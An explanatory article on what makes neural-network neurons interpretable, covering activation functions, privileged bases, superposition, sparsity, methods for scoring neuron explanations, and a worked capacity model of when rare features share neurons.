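# What makes a neuron legible: activation functions, normalization, sparsity and the choice of inputs

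## Neurons, features and the two meanings of sparsity

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, whose values are called the layer's activations on that input. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent. The simplest way to begin is to pick one position in the list, run many inputs through the network, and look at what the inputs with the highest values at that position have in common. A neuron is one such position, read just after the layer's activation function (a simple formula described below). It fires on an input when its value is clearly different from zero.

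How much we learn from this method depends on the neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, that each fire for curves at a particular orientation. When they rotated a picture that made one of these neurons fire, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The same network also contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of anything common to cats and cars. Language models have neurons like this too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server)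 and Korean text.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace how a network computes something. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

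The term "feature" is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is a feature and no neuron is polysemantic. If only concepts that humans understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure in a model that predicts how proteins fold. The paper tentatively adopts a third definition, in which features are properties of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

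Deciding whether features are "unrelated" also takes judgment. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that fires whether the dog faces left or right. It combines two cases that the network detects separately, but most people would call it a neuron for one thing. "Legible" is the more useful word in practice. A neuron is legible when a person or a language model can describe its responses briefly and then predict them on new inputs. Legible neurons and monosemantic neurons are mostly the same ones, but a neuron that tracks a single property no human has a name for would be monosemantic and illegible.

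### Inside an MLP layer

Most work on neurons in language models concerns one component of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Both layers add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far, which is why researchers call it the residual stream. Writing h for the stream and N for normalization, the two steps of a block, in the standard form that *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) retains for its attention and MLP layers, are:

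h′ = h + Attention(N(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(N(h′))

Normalization rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters a layer, usually by dividing by a measure of how large or spread out its entries are. Doubling every entry beforehand therefore leaves the layer's input almost unchanged.

The MLP layer itself works in three steps. With x for the normalized vector, a matrix U (the up projection) turns x into a longer list of weighted sums, an activation function f acts on each sum separately, and a matrix D (the down projection) turns the result back into a vector of the original length:

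MLP(x) = D f(Ux)

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) uses a comparison model in which x has 768 entries and the middle list has 3,072. Those 3,072 numbers, after f is applied, are the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a row of U, which sets the pattern in the stream that activates it, and a column of D, which sets what it adds to the stream when it is active.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the oldest of the common activation functions. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smoothed versions of ReLU. In the formulas below, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid.

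| Function | Formula | Value at −3 | Value at −1 | Value at 1 | Value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

The small negative values that GELU and SiLU produce make it harder to count how often a neuron fires. A ReLU neuron's output is either exactly zero or positive, so the count is unambiguous. A GELU or SiLU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for firing, and the count depends on which threshold they choose.

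Most current models use a gated layer, which computes two lists of weighted sums and multiplies them entry by entry. The most common kind is SwiGLU. With a third matrix G for the gate, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, it is:

SwiGLU(x) = D (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

In such a layer, "neuron" usually means an entry of the product, which is the number that D multiplies. It can be strongly negative. For example, if the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, the neuron's value is about −5.7. The third matrix also adds parameters. To keep the total the same, Shazeer cut the middle list from 3,072 entries to 2,048, so a gated layer has a third fewer neurons than an ungated layer with the same number of parameters.

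Gated layers were adopted for their performance, not their legibility. Shazeer compared them on prediction and language tests, and SwiGLU beat ReLU at equal size, with a held-out log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the result. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) reports that gated units have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU. Much of the older evidence about neurons comes from models without gates, so it may not apply to current ones.

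### Why the axes are special

For many of the vectors in a network, we shouldn't expect a single coordinate to mean anything. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed an activation function (SoLU) meant to make neurons more legible, gives the standard argument. Suppose a vector sits between two matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear in between. If we multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix M and the second by its inverse M⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function, but the vector in the middle has different coordinates. Since the coordinates can change without affecting the network's behavior, there is no reason to treat any particular set of them as the meaningful one. This is true of word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the input) and, to a first approximation, of the residual stream.

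When an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating a vector before applying it and rotating back afterwards generally changes the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, and the rotation changed which coordinates were negative.

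In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear changes to a layer's neurons can pass through different activation functions. With no activation function, any invertible matrix is allowed. ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, and a sigmoid allows only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for GELU, too, every permitted change is a combination of reordering and rescaling. Neither reordering nor rescaling mixes neurons together.

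Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They either randomly reordered and rescaled the values going into one layer's activation function or randomly rotated them. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost significantly less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation.

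A set of axes that the architecture or the training singles out in this way is a privileged basis, and MLP neurons have one. The same argument applies to SwiGLU, because its multiplication also works entry by entry. In SwiGLU, however, flipping the signs of both a neuron's row in U and its column in D leaves the output unchanged, so whether the neuron goes positive or negative for a given feature is arbitrary in itself.

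A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for meaning in single neurons. It encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, neuron 4e:55 is in a ReLU layer with a privileged basis, yet it responds to several unrelated features.

### Superposition

One explanation for neurons like 4e:55 is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them, which is called superposition. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. A reading taken along one direction then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

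A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, built from features for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues expected another clean car neuron in the next layer, but found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing is hard to explain as a failure to distinguish the two.

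Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. A layer that holds more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a minimal example in which two features start on separate neurons and the pair of feature directions is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and rotating back recovers the features perfectly. A count of polysemantic neurons in a real model therefore does not, by itself, measure how much superposition the model contains.

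### Rare features, rarely firing neurons

The word "sparse" turns up constantly in this subject with two meanings, and they pull in opposite directions.

Feature sparsity describes how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head, and most words in a text are not part of a reference to Martin Luther King. When features are rare, a network can store two of them in one number with little error, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two features each occur independently with probability p, and the network has a single number h in which to store them. It sets h = 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A ReLU applied to h then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features occur at once, because the 1 and the −1 cancel and the network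 misses both. That happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². If the network instead uses h for only one feature and always treats the other as absent, the expected error is p. The two errors are equal when each feature occurs on half of all inputs. When each occurs on 1% of inputs, sharing h gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping a feature gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as much.

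Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions of their own. Determining exactly when a network should share requires a fuller calculation of capacity.

Sparsity can also describe neurons. A neuron fires sparsely when it has a low activation density, meaning that it fires on a small share of inputs. (*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, instead uses "activation density" for how often a feature occurs in its synthetic data.) Some activation functions are designed to produce sparse firing, such as TopK, which keeps the K largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. This is useful because neurons that fire sparsely are often more legible, as simple arithmetic would lead us to expect.

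Suppose many features occur independently, each on 1% of inputs. A neuron that fires for one of them has a density of 1%. A neuron that fires for any of 50 of them has a density of about 39.5%, because the probability that all 50 are absent is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%.

| Features the neuron fires for | Activation density | Chance that a given one of them is present when the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
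| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.6% |

The last column shows why a shared neuron is hard to read. Seeing the 50-feature neuron fire raises the probability of any particular feature from 1% to only 2.5%, so a researcher learns almost nothing about whether that feature is present. The example also shows how the two kinds of sparsity conflict. Rarer features encourage sharing, but a neuron shared by many features fires more often than a neuron that represents only one.

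The independence assumption affects how often the neuron fires. If the 50 features never occurred together, it would fire on 50% of inputs. If they always occurred together, it would fire on 1%, though one might then fairly call them a single feature. Real features lie between these extremes.

Density depends on how many features a neuron responds to and how common each one is, so density alone doesn't reveal the number of features. The word "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty of ordinary English. A neuron that fires on every "the" and on nothing else therefore has a density of about 5%, and a one-line description predicts it perfectly. A neuron that fires for both Korean text and chess notation is polysemantic, but if each appears independently on one input in ten thousand, its density is only 0.02%, about 250 times lower. Low density is a reasonable hint of legibility when the features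 are about equally common, but when their frequencies differ widely, the less legible neuron can have the lower density.

Forcing neurons to fire rarely doesn't guarantee that each one represents a single feature, either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation is that a language model often predicts the next word better when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly and leaves the others out.

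## How researchers score whether a neuron is legible

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a perfectly legible neuron. For example, a neuron stands for the concept of blue if its value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that value pushes the model's output toward or away from things to do with blue. Checking both conditions fully takes a lot of work, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use quicker measures that each test only part of this description.

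### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest measure is to run a large dataset through the model, collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly (its top activating examples), and ask a person whether the examples have something in common. Elhage and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate SoLU, though they later had doubts about what the ratings had shown.

Top examples are a good source of hypotheses, but they are a small and unrepresentative sample. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an early layer of the smallest Pythia language model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But in a search of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would probably think the neuron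 detects one German word fragment.

The result also depends on which dataset the examples come from. Examples that share a topic often share a word too, which makes it unclear whether the neuron responds to the topic or the word.

### Describing a neuron and predicting its activations

A stricter test is whether a description of the neuron predicts its activations on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400).

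*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring procedure that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and found the five that contained each neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 read those five excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means their patterns match perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

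Most neurons scored badly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and said most of these were "not very interesting". In the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 and report that scores fell in deeper layers and larger models.

A neuron with a low score may still represent a single concept. OpenAI notes that it might be a concept humans have no word for. GPT-4 might also miss a pattern that a person would see. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, instead of scoring individual neurons. These directions scored 0.718 on average. The search optimized the score itself, which inflates the average, but the result does suggest that the layer contains describable patterns that single neurons don't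 isolate.

The score also depends on the experimental setup. When Lee and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 write the descriptions, a simpler prompt raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The same change made almost no difference with GPT-4. A comparison between two models' neurons is therefore fair only if the explainer, the prompt and the predictor stay the same.

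People can rate descriptions much more highly than automated scoring does. Five of the paper's authors rated descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original work, and gave GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. In Lee and colleagues' automated test, descriptions of neurons chosen by the same cut-off averaged only 0.23, so a description can look right beside a few highlighted examples and still predict poorly.

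#### Testing the best descriptions

High scores are unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons that scored 0.8 or more and sampled 300 of them. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected strings that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

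On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings its description named (a precision of 0.64), and the description covered 50% of the strings that made the neuron fire (a recall of 0.50). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions were still informative, since their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

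The original score misses such errors because it uses so little text. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring set contains five top examples, which all contain "2000", and five random excerpts, so only a random excerpt could reveal the mistake. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5%, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

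Simulation scoring favors descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature fires, but it also covers "stop" in other contexts, and simulation scoring does little to penalize those extra cases.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons to represent the concepts named in their descriptions. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran these swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons with related descriptions. Choosing neurons by their description scores worked about as well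 as choosing them at random, except on numerical tasks, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked far better. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

A neuron can fail this test even if its description is accurate, because no single swap will change the answer when a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons. Bills and colleagues used a less demanding causal check called ablation scoring. It tests whether the predictions can substitute for the neuron by replacing its real values with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changes. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so they relied mostly on correlation.

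### Predicting a concept from a few neurons

In probing, a researcher starts with a concept, such as French text, labels inputs by whether they contain it, and trains a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the model's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons.

The main difficulty is choosing them. A common rule scores each neuron i by how much its average activation aᵢ differs between the two groups of inputs:

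sᵢ = |mean(aᵢ with the concept) − mean(aᵢ without it)|

The researcher keeps the k neurons with the largest scores and trains the probe on those. When k is above 1, this can select a poor set because two high-scoring neurons may carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues used the rule as a first filter and then refined the choice. One of their methods trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats. Another finds the provably best set among the filtered neurons, but is practical only when k is small. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models.

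If a probe succeeds at k = 1, one neuron separates the inputs with the concept from those without it in that dataset, but the neuron may also respond to other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound word, such as "social security", from other phrases containing one of its two words. On a wider range of text, those neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

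Rare concepts make the problem worse. Suppose a neuron fires on every token in a paper's title and on 0.2% of all other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it makes only two mistakes. But in a million tokens of ordinary text that include 1,000 title tokens, it fires on all of those and on about 2,000 others, so titles account for only a third of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron was legible, but under a broader description.

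Failure at k = 1 is also ambiguous. If a probe for athletes needs several neurons, the model may be storing the concept in superposition, or it may have a separate clean neuron for each sport. Checking whether those neurons fire together helps distinguish these cases, but it doesn't help with a concept like "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with three legible neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

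Switching a neuron off also gives evidence about its role. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, setting a French neuron to zero increased prediction error on French text by 8%, with little effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron increased error on French text by only 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can therefore track a concept closely yet have little influence alone, which is a reason not to read too much into the failure of Huang and colleagues' single-neuron swaps.

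### A ratio for networks with known features

In a small network trained on synthetic data, the researcher knows every feature and can present them one at a time. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, divide a neuron's largest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all of them. With h(Fⱼ) for the neuron's activation when only feature j is present, at a strength of 1:

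r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ))

The denominator ignores negative responses, which matter for functions like GELU. In practice, it also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron that responds to only one feature has a ratio of 1, and one that responds equally to five has a ratio of 0.2.

| Responses to single features | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
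| 1 for one feature, 0.002 for each of 511 others | 0.49 |

The last neuron looks legible on any list of its strongest responses, but its many tiny responses add up to slightly more than its one large response. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic only if its ratio exceeds 0.999. They acknowledge that this cut-off is arbitrary, though many neurons in the network they plotted had a ratio of almost exactly 1.

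The ratio can miss a neuron's responses to combinations of features. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2f₁ + 0.8f₂ + 0.8f₃ − 1), where each f is the strength of a feature. At full strength and alone, the first feature gives an output of 1 and the other two give 0, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But when the second and third features occur together at full strength, the neuron outputs 0.6. Jermyn and colleagues' data usually had about eight features present at once, so the network regularly receives such combinations. The ratio also gives common and rare features equal weight, and nobody can calculate it for a real language model without a complete list of the model's features.

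### Strong and weak activations

Most of these measures emphasize a neuron's strongest activations, which often look more consistent than the rest. Suppose one feature drives a neuron to 10 and another drives it to 6, and each occurs 1,000 times in a dataset. The top 20 examples will all contain the first feature, even though the second causes half of the firing. Weaker activations can also come from several features that each overlap slightly with the neuron's input weights, in which case they have no single cause.

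Whether this matters depends on how much the weaker activations affect the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image. (A neuron here is a channel, which applies the same detector across the whole image, and they ranked images by its average value.)

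| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Images in the top 0.2% each had about eight times the effect of an average image, but they are so few that they account for very little of the total effect. One neuron fired most strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, so someone looking only at its top examples would miss the second role.

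These percentages probably don't carry over to neurons that fire rarely. In ResNet-50, the half of the images with weaker activations accounted for 23% of the effect, so the neurons must have been active on many of them. If a ReLU neuron fires on only 1% of inputs, setting it to zero changes the output only on those inputs. Examining only the strongest activations should therefore miss less of a rarely firing neuron's effect, although the weaker activations within that 1% could still have a different meaning.

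Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that different concepts occupy different bands of a neuron's values. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden-state vector passed between layers, not an MLP neuron. Their concepts are the class labels of datasets, such as sports or business news. For each class, a coordinate's values formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the coordinates most strongly associated with a class, the distributions for different classes had different centers and limited overlap. In one coordinate of a Llama model, the texts near the center of the technology range were technology stories, but those near the top leaned toward business, with phrases like "subscription plans", so the coordinate's highest values were a poor guide to its typical ones.

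Haider and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from models by altering a coordinate only when its value fell within that concept's band. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than altering the coordinate at every value. The bands are useful for intervention, but they overlapped heavily in early layers and in less relevant coordinates. One would also expect a bell shape from any sum of many small contributions, so the shape doesn't show that the model reserves a band for each concept.

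### Giving one neuron several descriptions

If a neuron does several things, a single description will be vague or incomplete. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", and fit the weights to its whole range of activations. Two methods from 2026 instead separate the neuron's roles.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron in an image model into several smaller units. The method takes the image regions that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. If dogs and violins both activate the neuron, they should do so through different inputs, so the contributions should form separate clusters. The method creates one unit per cluster and divides the original neuron's input weights among them. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the units' values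 sum exactly to the neuron's value before its activation function, and the network's behavior doesn't change. Because the clusters come from the strongest activations, a role that appears only at weaker ones may not get its own unit.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives neurons in language models multiple descriptions. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from text that strongly activates a neuron and breaks them into single conditions. An algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and GPT-4o then revises one description per group over up to five rounds, using the description's prediction score as feedback. The method produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without it. In layer 5 of the Llama model, for example,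 the correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

The number of descriptions NeuronScope gives is a poor estimate of how many features a typical neuron represents. Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently firing neurons in each layer they chose, which are likely to be among the harder ones to read. Its grouping can also split one role into several. An older method gave one Llama neuron a single description, the names of certain US cities, often near a mention of a university, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world.

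## Theory: when rare features share neurons

The earlier example of two features stored in one number showed that sharing does little harm when features are rare, but it compared only two schemes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) works out the best arrangement for any number of features and neurons, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

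### Two features and one neuron

In this model, the features xᵢ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to compute a weighted sum of the squared features, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network's output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The loss is the average squared difference between the output and y.

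The smallest interesting case has two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron gives both features the weight w, it computes:

(wx₁ + wx₂)² = w²x₁² + w²x₂² + 2w²x₁x₂

The target contains the first two terms but not the third, which is interference. Setting the second feature's weight to zero would remove the interference, but it would also remove x₂² from the output.

The better choice depends on how much each kind of error varies, since the constant can cancel any average error. The product x₁x₂ always has a variance of 1. The square x₂² has a variance of k − 1, where k is the average of x⁴. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is its kurtosis, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. Higher kurtosis therefore increases the error from leaving a feature out, but not the error from confusing two features.

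If the neuron represents only x₁, the loss is k − 1. If it shares, with n = w², the loss is:

2(k − 1)(1 − n)² + 4n²

The best value of n is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which brings the loss down to 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is less than k − 1 exactly when k is greater than 3.

To connect kurtosis to rarity, suppose a feature is zero except with probability p, when it is equally likely to be +s or −s. Its variance is ps², so a variance of 1 requires s² = 1/p. Its kurtosis is then ps⁴ = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3, so sharing is favored for features rarer than that.

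| Probability p | Kurtosis k | Loss with one feature ignored | Loss with both sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 3.27 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 3.92 |

The cut-off of 1/3 applies only to features with a fixed size. In general, k is the kurtosis of the nonzero values divided by p. If those values are spread evenly between −a and a, k is 1.8/p and sharing is better whenever p is below 0.6. The earlier example, which had a different readout and loss, broke even at p = 1/2, so no single cut-off applies in every case.

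### Capacity as a budget

With more features, some may share more than others, so we need a measure of how much room each one has. Let wᵢ be the list of weights connecting feature i to the neurons, which we can treat as the feature's direction. Scherlis and colleagues define its capacity as:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. The dot product wᵢ·wⱼ is zero when the two directions are at right angles, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. Two features that share one neuron equally have a capacity of 1/2 each, and three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have 2/3 each.

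The capacities add up to at most D, the number of neurons, and the total can be lower. For example, two directions of equal length 45 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of 2/3 each. Their total is 4/3, so they waste part of the two available dimensions.

Capacity also has a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and the estimate we get by taking the dot product of the layer's values with that feature's direction. A nonlinear method can do much better, so a capacity of 1/2 doesn't mean that half of the feature is lost. In the example of two features stored in one number, Shi and colleagues calculate that any linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, whereas the ReLU readout explains about 99% when p is 0.01.

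Features share a fixed total capacity. The marginal value of capacity for a feature is the reduction in loss from giving it slightly more. Suppose two features both have capacities between 0 and 1, and one has a higher marginal value. Moving a little capacity to it from the other would reduce the loss, so at the optimum all partly represented features must have the same marginal value. The network ignores a feature if its marginal value is below this shared value even at zero capacity, and gives it a full dimension if its marginal value is still above the shared value as its capacity reaches 1.

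This rule requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that, for each allocation within the budget, some set of directions achieves it, so it doesn't depend on the quadratic activation.

Whether features share neurons depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gains more of it. If the marginal value falls, the network does best by spreading capacity across features. If it rises, moving capacity from one feature to another makes the next transfer more worthwhile, so the transfers continue until one of the two has a capacity of 0 or 1.

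### Why the threshold is 3

For any number of features, with nᵢ for the squared length of wᵢ, the loss in the quadratic model is:

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first part is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is interference. By the definition of capacity, the squared dot products of feature i with all features, including itself, add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ. Subtracting its product with itself, nᵢ², leaves the interference, so we can rewrite the loss as:

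L = Σᵢ [(k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Each feature's share of the loss now depends only on its own length and capacity. For a given capacity, the best length satisfies:

nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢCᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

Differentiating the loss with respect to Cᵢ gives a marginal value of 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ². Substituting the best length gives:

marginal value = 2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. When k is above 3, more capacity increases the denominator and lowers the marginal value, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. When k is below 3, returns increase and each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. When k is exactly 3, the marginal value is constant.

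The formula also shows how strongly rarity favors sharing. The marginal value of capacity at zero capacity is ((k − 1)/2)² times the marginal value at full capacity, or about 20 times at k = 10 and about 2,450 times at k = 100. When features are very rare, a little capacity is therefore worth far more to an ignored feature than to one that already has nearly full capacity.

### Six features and three neurons

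Scherlis and colleagues also calculated what happens when one feature has importance V and all the others have importance 1. With N features in total and D neurons, and k above 3, the network ignores the odd feature when:

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / ((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1))

It gives that feature a full dimension when:

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1))

For six features and three neurons, these bounds simplify to 10/(3k + 1) and 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4). The table gives their values for features of fixed size, where k = 1/p.

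| Probability p | Ignored below V = | Full dimension above V = |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.49 |

Rarity has a much larger effect on the lower bound than on the upper one. As features become rarer, the lower bound falls toward zero, so the network keeps features it would otherwise drop. The upper bound levels off at 2.5, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension however rare they all are.

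Between the bounds, a feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance. At p = 0.1, the odd feature has a capacity of 0.5 when V is 1, the same as the other five. When V is 1.5, its capacity is about 0.80, which leaves about 0.44 for each of the others. Once it has a full dimension, the other five share the remaining two and have 0.4 each. The same layer can therefore have one feature with its own direction and several that overlap heavily.

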